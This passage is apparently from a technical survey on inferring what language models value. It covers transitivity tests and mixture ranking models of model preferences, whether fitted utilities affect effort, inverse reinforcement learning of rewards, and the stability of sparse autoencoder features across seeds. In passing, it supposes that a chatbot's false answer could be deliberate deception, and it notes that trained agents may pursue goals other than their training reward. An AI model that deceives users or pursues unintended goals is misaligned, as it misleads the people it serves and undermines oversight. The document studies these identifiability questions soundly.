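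Independent noise alone doesn't guarantee strong transitivity, which requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C with at least the larger of those two probabilities. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 in a Thurstonian model, with standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. A beats B with probability 0.63 and B beats C with probability 0.92, but A beats C with probability only 0.74. *Utility Engineering* gives every outcome its own standard deviation, so its model can violate strong transitivity in this way. It can't produce a cycle of majorities, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

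Chawla and colleagues ordered the items by average win rate and measured how far each triple fell short of the condition:

deficit = max(max(p_AB, p_BC) − p_AC, 0),

where p_AB is the share of comparisons in which A beat B. To find out how large the average deficit would be from sampling error alone, they fitted a curve that converts the difference between two items' average win rates into a win probability. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls. They simulated 1,000 datasets from it and compared the deficits.

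On the pooled data, the test rejected a single ranking in nearly all cases. It also rejected one within every fixed combination of prompt and order, for all 27 pairs of language model and task in Chawla and colleagues' table, so wording and order effects are not the main cause. The typical deficit exceeded the simulated one by 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, but by only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. An excess as small as 0.0002 may come from the test itself, which uses the average win rate in place of the latent score. Chawla and colleagues justify this substitution for scores that are close together, but the scores of cities with very different populations probably are not.

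These results are evidence against a single scale with equal noise, but not necessarily against the model in *Utility Engineering*. They are also compatible with that model's high predictive accuracy. In the example with means of 2, 1 and 0, predicting each winner from the means gets all three majorities right, even though strong transitivity fails. Cycles of majorities would be harder to explain with that model, and Chawla and colleagues show one. In pairwise choices, GPT-OSS 20B more often sacrificed a male athlete than a male executive, the executive than an old woman, and the old woman than the athlete. The average deficit, however, combines such cycles with milder violations.

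### How consistent rankings combine into a cycle

Suppose that a language model draws one of three rankings at random for each answer, with equal probability, and then follows it exactly.

| Ranking | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | Yes | Yes | No |
| B-C-A | No | Yes | Yes |
| C-A-B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Share of answers | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Each ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet described the same paradox in voting. Chawla and colleagues think it could arise in language models because developers train them on text by millions of authors and feedback from many annotators, whose values differ.

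A mixture of rankings cannot explain every cycle. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements in the table, so the three shares can add up to at most 2. If a language model chose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 90% of the time, the shares would add up to 2.7, which no mixture could produce.

Weaker cycles have a different problem, because several mixtures fit them. If A is chosen over B, B over C and C over A, each 60% of the time, the answers could come from the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B with a weight of 4/15 each and the other three possible rankings with 1/15 each. They could also come from only four rankings, with weights of 20% for A-B-C, 40% for B-C-A, 20% for C-A-B and 20% for A-C-B. Each answer may use a new ranking, so the data do not show which answers belong together. More answers about the same three pairs would not remove the ambiguity.

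### The mixture Bradley-Terry model

With more items, a researcher can narrow the possibilities by assuming a form for each ranking's noise. Chawla and colleagues start from the Bradley-Terry model, a random utility model in which option i beats option j with probability σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where θ is an option's score and σ is the logistic function. It resembles a Thurstonian model with the same variance for every option. Their mixture Bradley-Terry model adds several sets of scores and some coin flips:

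P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)].

For each answer, component k applies with probability πₖ. Within a component, the answer is a fair coin flip with probability αₖ and otherwise follows that component's scores. If αₖ is 0.2 and i scores 2 points higher than the alternative, i wins with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.80. The scores in each component add up to zero, which fixes the origin.

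The model allows up to five components, and its prior favours putting most of the weight on a few. Chawla and colleagues summarise the weights by an effective number of components, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), which is 1 if one component has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally. On the car dilemmas, human answers gave weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, or about 2.6 effective components. The largest component tended to favour protecting children and pregnant women, and the next largest favoured protecting doctors and executives. Several components are to be expected there because the answers came from many people. Gemma 4 31B had a single component, and its rank correlation with the largest human component was 0.68.

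To check whether the extra parameters were useful, Chawla and colleagues repeatedly held out all comparisons for a fifth of the pairs and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as single-scale Bradley-Terry models, including one with coin flips. Its gains were largest on half-lives and the car dilemmas, and small or absent on jokes and cities. Because the mixture was fitted without any comparisons of the held-out pairs, this is fair evidence that one Bradley-Terry scale is too rigid for some tasks. Chawla and colleagues did not include a Thurstonian model with separate variances in this test, the version *Utility Engineering* uses.

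### How far to trust the number of rankings

Better prediction does not show that the components are real or that their number is right. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not be identifiable, and they tested it on simulated choices from known mixtures. They report that it recovered up to four components accurately and five less accurately, although the simulations they describe in detail used one, two, three and five components. In an example with five, the estimated scores correlated at 0.95 with the true ones, and most of the error was in the components with little weight. Recovery failed when most answers were coin flips, and when there were many components with similar scores.

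Three of the 28 estimates of the effective number of components for language models are close to five, where recovery is worst: 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the car dilemmas, 4.86 for OLMo 3 7B on cities and 4.48 for Qwen 2.5 14B on half-lives. The effective number cannot exceed five in this model, so the narrow interval around the highest estimate, 4.86 to 4.91, is little guide to the result of a fit that allows ten components. Four other fits failed convergence checks. One of these checks compares separate runs of the sampling algorithm.

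The mixture also leaves many of the original violations unexplained. The effective number of components was 1.00 in eight of the 28 cases, although the transitivity test had rejected a single ranking in all eight. One of these, OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, has an excess deficit of 0.077, among the largest in the study. The number of components also does not correspond closely to the predictive gains. Chawla and colleagues attribute the small gains on cities to fits that nearly reduce to one component, but four of the seven language models had effective numbers between 2.2 and 4.9 on that task.

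Some components look more like adjustments for particular items than alternative systems of value. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two components, with weights of 29% and 12%, and 41st in the largest component. Denver is the 19th-largest US city. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and distinguish it from differences in values, but the statistical model represents both the same way.

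Chawla and colleagues did not fit two other explanations that could produce similar violations. One is comparison along several dimensions. Suppose a rule spares the younger of two people, unless their ages differ by less than ten years, in which case it spares the one of higher status. Given a low-status person of 30, a middle-status person of 36 and a high-status person of 42, the rule spares the 36-year-old over the 30-year-old, the 42-year-old over the 36-year-old, and the 30-year-old over the 42-year-old. It produces this cycle every time, which no mixture of rankings can do.

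The remaining explanation is correlated noise, which affects several options together, for instance if all elderly people score higher in some answers and lower in others. A mixture is a special case of correlated noise, because a switch between components changes many scores at once. Chawla and colleagues concede that they cannot separate the two without modelling the correlations. Counting majority cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, would help, because normally distributed correlated noise can break strong transitivity but cannot produce these cycles.

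### What simulated data can check

Chawla and colleagues used a check called parameter recovery on known mixtures. The researcher chooses parameter values, simulates data from them, fits the model and compares the estimates with the chosen values. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, used this check on a model of decisions under uncertainty and found that it can succeed for one parameter while the estimates of the others remain imprecise.

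In Helzner's model, the value of option r is its expected utility, ηᵣ = Σₖ ψᵣₖ vₖ, where ψᵣₖ is the believed probability that r leads to consequence k and vₖ is the utility of that consequence. The probability of choosing r is proportional to exp(αηᵣ). Choice is random when the sensitivity α is 0 and concentrates on the option with the highest expected utility as α grows. Utility again has no natural origin or unit, so Helzner sets the worst consequence to 0 and the best to 1, which also fixes the unit of α.

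The simulations recovered α precisely but gave little information about beliefs or utilities. Consider an option that leads either to a middling consequence or to the worst one, which has utility 0. If the middling consequence has probability 0.8 and utility 0.5, the option's expected utility is 0.4, the same as if the probability were 0.5 and the utility 0.8. Choices depend only on the product of the two numbers. Across many options, probability and utility no longer trade off exactly, because the same rule converts every option's description into probabilities, but realistic samples still barely distinguish beliefs from utilities.

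Helzner then added choices with stated probabilities, where beliefs play no part. In theory, adding these choices makes the utilities identifiable. But with the total number of choices held constant, it narrowed the utilities' credible intervals by less than 1%. Precise estimates would need far more data than the study simulated.

Simulation-based calibration is a related check for Bayesian models. The researcher draws parameter values from the prior, simulates data from them, fits the model, and records where each true value ranks among draws from the posterior. With 99 posterior draws there are 100 possible ranks, and over many repetitions each should occur about equally often. If the lowest and highest ranks occur too often, the posterior is too narrow.

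Helzner's models pass this check for each parameter separately, including the beliefs and utilities that the data hardly constrain. A procedure that ignored the data and returned the prior would also pass, because the true value and the draws would come from the same distribution. A calibrated posterior can therefore still be too wide to be useful. To find out whether it is, a researcher can compare it with the prior and check whether a change in one parameter can offset a change in another.

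To illustrate the method, Helzner applied it to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on insurance claims and bets about urns, and tested whether sensitivity changed with the sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a language model's output. Helzner found a structured effect in two of the four combinations of model and task, and the results for the other two were inconclusive. Because α depends on the convention for utilities and on the set of consequences, Helzner supports comparing sensitivity only within one experimental design.

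Both checks use data simulated from the model being tested, so neither can show that the model has the wrong form. A more demanding check of the mixture of rankings would simulate choices from a single utility scale with unequal variances or correlated noise, then count the components in the fitted mixture.

### Whether fitted utilities affect behaviour

Even a well-determined utility scale may describe only how a language model answers questions about preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted Thurstonian utilities to seven language models in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The 28 fits predicted held-out choices with 94.4% average accuracy.

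The same language models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imaginary competition. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won, and varied only whether that outcome came from the top or the bottom third of the model's own utility scale. Three other language models judged the entries in pairs without seeing the promised outcomes.

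| Comparison | Wins for the version named first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Added plea for effort against none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The plea for effort improved on the baseline prompt, so the language models could evidently produce differences in quality and the judges could detect them. The models' preferred outcomes had little or no such effect, and larger gaps in utility did not produce larger differences. High-utility outcomes also did not beat the baseline, although the entries still had room to improve. Allowing the models to reason before writing essays made no difference.

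The harmful outcomes complicate this conclusion because they presumably rank low on the language models' own scales, and they did lower the quality of the entries, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed refusals. In three of the four domains, even the low-utility outcomes involved saving lives, so the main comparison may have missed an effect that appears only for outcomes a language model strongly rejects. But Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful causes because developers had probably trained models against them, so the decline could reflect safety training rather than a general utility scale.

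Fitted utilities do predict some behaviour beyond forced choices. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest language models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues, in which preferences predicted donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The answer to the museum question selects an outcome, as in a forced choice, whereas in the competition an outcome was only a reward for good writing. The results therefore count against treating fitted utilities as motives for effort, but they do not rule out that utilities would guide an agent whose actions directly determine the outcome.

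## Reward functions inferred from a model's behaviour

An agent that acts over many steps may accept a small loss now for a larger gain later, so its goal is hard to infer from a single choice. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and searches for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that collects the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an observed policy and searches for a reward function that would explain it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that this requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the policy depends on the reward function. Even with such a model, several reward functions usually fit the same policy.

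### Different rewards for the same policy

Suppose an agent is in state A or state B, and at each step either stays or moves to the other state. It earns 1 whenever it stays in B and nothing otherwise. It discounts later rewards by a factor γ of 0.5 per step. Staying in B forever is then worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. From A, moving at once is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, and waiting one step before moving is worth 0.5, so the best policy is to go to B and stay there.

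Now give each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. With Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 4, the rewards change as follows:

| Step | Original reward | Addition | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay in B | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| B to A | 0 | −4 | −4 |

Staying in B now gives a reward of −1 per step, but the best policy is the same. From B, staying forever is worth −2, and leaving is worth −3.5 even if the agent comes straight back. From A, moving is still worth 1 and waiting 0.5. The original reward suggests an agent that likes being in B, while the new one suggests an agent that likes arriving in B and stays only because leaving would be worse.

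Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. Over a long sequence of steps, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every plan from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the ranking of plans stays the same. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (2026) finds a similar ambiguity for policies that change by Bayesian updating. Such an update determines only the combination of the reward and a difference in continuation values, which measure what the agent can expect afterwards.

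### How much each behavioural model leaves open

Skalse and Abate characterise exactly which rewards are compatible with a policy under three behavioural models. An optimal agent always takes the best action. A Boltzmann-rational agent sometimes takes worse actions, with a probability that falls exponentially with the loss in long-run value. A maximal causal entropy agent maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random.

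Optimal behaviour leaves the most open, because it reveals which action is best but not by how much. In the two-state example, any reward below 1.5 for moving from B to A gives the same optimal policy. The noisy agents reveal more, since the frequency of an inferior action depends on how inferior it is. For a maximal causal entropy agent, the average reward for action a in state s is

R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)],

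where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes the action, α is the weight of the randomness bonus, and V is the value of a state. The researcher can observe π but not V, and any choice of V gives a reward that fits. Two such choices differ by potential shaping, so one number per state remains free even if the researcher knows γ, α and the dynamics of the environment. The same is true for a Boltzmann-rational agent.

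Unlike two earlier analyses, Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on the next state, which exposes a further ambiguity. Suppose an action leads equally often to outcome G or outcome H. A reward of 4 for G and 0 for H averages 2, and so does a reward of 2 for both. An agent whose choices depend only on average reward will behave the same way in either case.

All of this assumes that the behavioural model is right. Suppose that an agent chooses a reward of 1 now over a reward of 3 one step later, because its discount factor γ is 0.3 and the later reward is worth 0.9 to it. A researcher who assumes a γ of 0.9 will conclude that the later reward is below 1.11. Skalse and Abate derive necessary and sufficient conditions for how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. They consider some misspecification unavoidable, at least in models of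 people, and cite experiments in which a wrong model caused large errors in the inferred reward, which shrank as the model became more accurate.

### Goals, competence and beliefs

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat the behavioural model as unknown. They call it a planner, a function p that turns a reward R into a policy. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. If we define the planner −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R), then whenever (p, R) fits, (−p, −R) also fits, because (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. For example, an agent that goes to one place and stays there could be perfectly maximising R or perfectly minimising −R. Similarly, a chatbot that gives a false answer may have tried to inform the user and failed, or it may have misled them on purpose.

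Further observation cannot help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume complete knowledge of the policy. A natural response is to prefer the simplest pair, but they argue that this fails too. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any pair that fits can generate the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. Some absurd pairs come very close to this limit:

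- a planner that produces π whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that looks only one step ahead, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

A realistic account of a person's values and biases would probably need a longer program, and reversing the signs of its planner and reward would barely lengthen it. The argument is partly informal because program length depends on the programming language, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

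If every reward remains possible, then for any policy an assistant adopts, its regret (its shortfall from the best policy) is at least half the largest possible regret under some reward. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that researchers must add normative assumptions about the reward or the planner, and that they cannot derive these assumptions from observation.

A false belief can also produce the same behaviour as a harmful goal. In Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026), a delivery drone sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as its destination. Someone who saw only the landing could not tell whether a false belief or a harmful goal caused it. Richens and Everitt prove that a researcher who already knows an agent's goal can recover an approximate causal model of its environment from near-optimal choices under many interventions. Recovering both the goal and the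 model from behaviour alone is impossible without further assumptions.

### Acting when several rewards fit

Reward functions that fit the same behaviour can have different optimal actions in a new setting. Suppose γ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the two-state example. Under the original reward, the agent should still go to B and stay. Under the shaped reward, staying in B forever now gives a discounted return of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, while leaving gives a single reward of −4, so the agent should leave B and remain in A.

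A change in the environment's dynamics can have the same effect. Suppose the agent can choose between an action that leads to G or H and an alternative that always gives a reward of 1. One reward function gives 4 for G and 0 for H, and another gives 2 for both. When G and H are equally likely, the first action has an average reward of 2 under both functions, so both favour it. In a new environment where G follows only 10% of the time, that average falls to 0.4 under the first function, which now favours the alternative, but stays at 2 under the second. Observing the agent in both environments would separate the two functions, and Skalse and Abate cite earlier work that reduces ambiguity in this way.

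Additional observations are not always available. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that most methods choose an arbitrary compatible reward and act as if it were the true one. Their method instead keeps the whole set of compatible rewards and chooses the policy whose worst loss over that set is smallest. Suppose only the two rewards for G and H remain. In the new environment, the first action loses 0.6 under one reward, and the alternative loses 1 under the other. Taking the first action 62.5% of the time limits the expected loss to 0.375 under both rewards.

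Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task. If it is too large, the researcher has to collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set, so it can fail if the behavioural model is wrong. A set wide enough to allow for any planner would contain every reward, and the worst-case loss would again be at least half of the maximum.

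### Rewards recovered from language models

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested whether inverse reinforcement learning could recover a known reward. They trained two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic output, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then fitted a new reward, a linear function of a model's hidden representation of a text, to score the trained model's non-toxic outputs above the original model's toxic ones. This procedure assumes that the trained model pursues its reward competently, which fixes the sign of the reward in advance.

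The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. When the original training had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model was only 50%, so the method depends on the behaviour it is given. Accuracy here means agreement with toxicity labels, not with the training reward. Both recovered rewards eventually became more accurate than the original classifier, so they must disagree with it on some sentences.

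The difference between the two models may not be due to size alone, because Joselowitz and colleagues also used a larger margin and a heavier penalty for the larger model. They also retrained the starting models with the recovered rewards. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2% under the original reward. Because the original reward barely reduced the larger model's toxicity in this test, the similar result is weak evidence that the method recovered that reward.

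Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward function after each of 60 training passes. Eight of these classified text similarly well but assigned different scores, with some penalising toxic text heavily and others giving high scores to non-toxic text. They regard this ambiguity as a strength, because the reward functions could represent different human preferences and a practitioner could choose between or combine them. But the original reward came from a single classifier, so the variation is not evidence of different preferences behind the model's behaviour. Some of the differences may also be harmless. For example, a reward of +1 for non-toxic text and −5 for toxic text differs from one of +5 and −1 only by a constant, so both rank outputs the same way.

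Even if we recovered the training reward exactly, we still would not know what a model is pursuing. Levine points out that a trained agent often does not adopt that reward as its goal, especially when deployment differs from training.

### Learning from the hardest pairs

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to reduce the ambiguity. They call a pair of outputs a failure if the fitted reward ranks the two wrongly or scores them almost equally, and they assume that these pairs are the most informative. Their method requires a larger difference in reward on failures, or gives them more weight. They prove that this shrinks the set of compatible reward parameters.

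The theorem is weaker than it sounds because the scale of a reward is usually a convention. Suppose a reward separates an easy pair by 1 and a hard pair by 0.1, and the method requires differences of at least 1 and 2. Multiplying the reward by 20 gives differences of 20 and 2, which satisfy both requirements. Any reward that ranks every pair correctly can be rescaled this way. If rescaled rewards count as the same explanation, the larger margin rules out none of the rewards that rank every pair correctly, although it may still change which one the training procedure finds.

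In the experiments, a distance called STARC compared each recovered reward with the original after removing differences in shift and scale. It ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 2. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, measured how well the reward classified outputs. For Pythia-410M and one type of loss, the results were:

| How the method chose failures | F1 | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
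| No special treatment | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| With toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| From the reward's own scores | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The version without labels was the furthest from the original reward in Patel and colleagues' own figures, although they write that it came closest. It was also the best classifier, so a reward can predict preferences better while matching the original less well. A smaller set of compatible rewards should make the STARC distance vary less between runs, but it did not vary less than it did for the standard method. The failure-based rewards appeared more useful for retraining. They reduced toxic output to about 6%, compared with 9% for standard inverse reinforcement learning and 4% for the original reward.

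### A distribution over rewards

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) report a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single estimate. They start with a normal prior on the weights of a linear reward and update it using a Bradley-Terry model of which output is better. They apply this method to language models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained to be less toxic or more helpful. Cai and colleagues (2025) had also approximated a posterior over rewards for language models, but Bou and colleagues say that Cai's group concentrated on efficient computation.

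Bou and colleagues first checked whether the posterior narrows as data arrive. They divided the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. For Llama-3.2-1B, the log-determinant of the covariance, a measure of the posterior's volume, was −897 after five rounds, compared with −196 for a single round. Accuracy was almost the same, at 75.2% and 76.0%. The large difference in volume is spread over the 2,048 dimensions of the model's hidden states, so the standard deviation for a typical weight is only about 16% smaller.

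The approximation can also make the posterior look narrower than it is, because it treats the weights as independent. Suppose two features always change together, so the data determine only the sum of their weights, to within 0.1. If each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1, the exact posterior gives each a standard deviation of about 0.7, since one can rise while the other falls. The independent approximation gives about 0.1. A shrinking volume is therefore not reliable evidence that the ambiguity has gone.

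Bou and colleagues also tested whether the reward is more uncertain for unfamiliar text. The variance of the reward correlated at 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from the linear form of the reward, whose variance grows with the size of the features whether or not the model has learned anything useful. In a more informative test, they inserted irrelevant marker words into some prompts and tried to identify the affected outputs. Using the variance of the reward gave an AUC of 0.86–0.88, compared with 0.63–0.71 for the average reward and 0.55–0.58 for a toxicity classifier.

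The strongest evidence comes from retraining. When Bou and colleagues optimised Llama-3.2-1B for the posterior mean reward after the first round, it avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text and its toxicity fell about as much as under the original reward. Retraining can therefore expose a reward that fits the pairs but gives high scores to bad outputs elsewhere. But this test uses only the posterior mean, so it does not check whether the reported uncertainty is right.

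## Sparse autoencoder features across random seeds and dictionary sizes

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are latent variables used to explain a network's activations, whereas traits, utilities and rewards are used to explain a model's behavior. SAE features are also far more numerous, since one dictionary can hold over 100,000. If each feature is a concept that the network uses, a second SAE trained on the same activations from a different random initialization should learn the same features.

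### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

An SAE receives an activation h, a vector of d numbers, and computes a longer vector z with F entries, most of which are zero. From z it then computes ĥ, an approximation of h:

z = σ(Eh + b), ĥ = Dz + c.

The columns of the decoder matrix D are the features' directions, and each entry of z is the strength with which the corresponding feature is active on the token. The encoder matrix E determines when each feature becomes active. Researchers usually fix the length of every column of D at 1, because otherwise one could double a direction and halve its activation without changing ĥ. Training adjusts the two matrices and the offsets b and c to minimise

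‖h − ĥ‖² + αS(z),

where the first term is the reconstruction error and S(z) is a penalty for activating many features at once, with weight α.

The variants differ mainly in σ and S. In a standard ReLU SAE, σ sets negative entries to zero, and S(z) is an L1 penalty, the sum of the activations. In a TopK SAE, σ keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. Suppose the encoder produces 2.0, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3 for four features. ReLU keeps the first three, although the penalty will push the small ones towards zero during training. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the 2.0. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

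### Comparing two dictionaries

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so comparing two dictionaries starts with pairing their features. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine between two features' directions. One method pairs each feature in dictionary A with its nearest neighbour in dictionary B, which may give several features the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. Suppose feature 1 in A has cosines of 0.9 and 0.3 with features X and Y in B, and feature 2 has cosines of 0.8 and 0.1. Both features have X as their nearest neighbour. The Hungarian algorithm pairs 2 with X and 1 with Y, for a total of 1.1, compared with 1.0 for the other pairing. On real SAEs the choice of method rarely matters. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the sets of features that found a match under the two methods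 overlapped by about 98%.

After pairing, many researchers count two features as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. This threshold is far above chance, since the nearest of 16,384 random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's activations would have a cosine of about 0.15. But it is much more lenient than the psychologists' threshold of 0.95 for factors.

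Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, use an average instead of a threshold. Their pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient is

PW-MCC = (1/F) Σ |cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)|,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the directions in pair i of the best one-to-one matching. The average and the share above a threshold can differ widely. If every pair has a cosine of 0.69, the PW-MCC is 0.69 but no features count as shared. If half the pairs have a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.1, the PW-MCC is only 0.55 but half of the features count as shared.

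### Thirty per cent shared, or an average of 0.8

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. They matched the encoder and decoder directions separately, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 30% of their features when trained with 131,000 features on one feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42% when trained with about 33,000 features on the smaller Pythia-160M.

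Training more SAEs on Pythia-160M slowly reduced the share of features unique to one SAE. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. The best-fitting curve for this decline levelled off above zero, though nine runs are a weak basis for extrapolation. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a network truly uses.

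Song and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can learn highly consistent features across seeds, and that researchers should report consistency alongside sparsity and reconstruction error. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on 500 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160M, using three seeds per configuration. The TopK SAEs reached a pairwise mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) of 0.82. On Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, TopK SAEs with 65,536 features reached 0.79.

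The choice of measure accounts for only part of the difference between these figures. If 42% of pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had 0.65, the PW-MCC would be 0.78 even though only 42% of features were shared. But in Paulo and Belrose's comparison on Pythia-160M, the average cosine was 0.72 for features with the same partner in both matchings and 0.33 for the others, so the overall average must have been below 0.72.

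The training settings probably explain part of the remaining difference. Song and colleagues tried several sparsity levels and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC, which for TopK on Pythia-160M was k = 20, the lowest value they tried. Their dictionary was also half the size of Paulo and Belrose's. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as either k or dictionary size increases, so both settings favoured agreement. The 0.82 is therefore better evidence of how consistent SAEs can be when tuned for consistency than of how consistent a typical published SAE is.

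### Which features reappear

An overall score doesn't identify which features depend on the seed. To find them, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained 96 TopK SAEs on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features and k = 64, and trained on the same billion tokens in the same order. The paper chose one SAE as an anchor and, for each of its features, counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a feature whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. A feature with a match in 57 of them has an estimated reappearance probability of 57/95 = 0.6.

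The mean probability was about 0.75. This is also the average share of the anchor SAE's features that have a match in one other SAE, so it is the same kind of figure as Paulo and Belrose's 42%. It is higher partly because features were matched without using the encoder, but the network and layer also differ.

The probability that a feature reappears averages 0.75, but it varies widely between features, with a large group near 1 and a smaller one near 0. The study classes a feature as stable if its probability is at least 0.95 and as unstable if it is at most 0.05. For what seems to be the same configuration, one of its tables gives 52% stable and 10% unstable, and another gives 45% and 8%. That leaves 38% or 47% of the features in neither class, and the experiments that compare the two classes exclude them.

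Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Song and colleagues also found that rarer features were less stable in their TopK SAEs, where matched features had an average cosine of 0.51 in the rarest group and 0.96 in the most frequent. When a language model described each GPT-2 feature, it used the word "substring" for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, and the word "phrase" for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones. Typical unstable features respond to words that begin with "Tro" or contain "wr", while typical stable ones respond to reflexive pronouns or to expressions of purpose such as "so as to". GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 features as stable or unstable from the descriptions alone.

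### What happens when the unstable features are removed

The same study then tested how much each group contributes by masking randomly chosen features, which means setting their activations to zero. The researchers measured the explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the total variance of the model's activations. Because unstable features are less active, they masked four of them for every stable feature masked in the other condition. Even so, masking unstable features barely changed the explained variance, while masking stable ones lowered it substantially. When the researchers inserted the masked reconstructions into GPT-2, masking stable features also hurt its next-token predictions much more.

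Low frequency alone can't explain this result. Four unstable features are active on 4 × 0.18% = 0.72% of tokens in total, more than the 0.44% for one stable feature. But both measurements are averages over ordinary text, so a feature that matters a great deal on a few tokens, such as one for a rare disease or a little-used language, would hardly affect them. For this reason, Song and colleagues warn that preferring consistent features could lead researchers to overlook rare but socially important patterns.

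### The same subspace with different axes

A feature may fail to reappear because the new SAE fails to capture something, or because it represents the same thing with different axes, as in factor rotation. Suppose some of the model's activations vary within a plane. One SAE has three features in that plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another has three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Feature activations cannot be negative, but each SAE can still reach any point in the plane by combining two of its three directions, so both can reconstruct the data perfectly. Yet each feature is at least 60 degrees from every feature in the other SAE, a cosine of at most 0.5, so none of them match.

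*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* presents three kinds of evidence that something similar happens in GPT-2:

- Equal-sized samples of features effectively fill 59–65% of the 768 dimensions if they are unstable and 80–81% if they are stable.
- The main directions of variation among the unstable features of one SAE closely approximate those of another.
- A classifier that learned to recognise unstable features by their directions in one SAE worked about as well on a different SAE, with an F1 score of roughly 0.7 in both cases.

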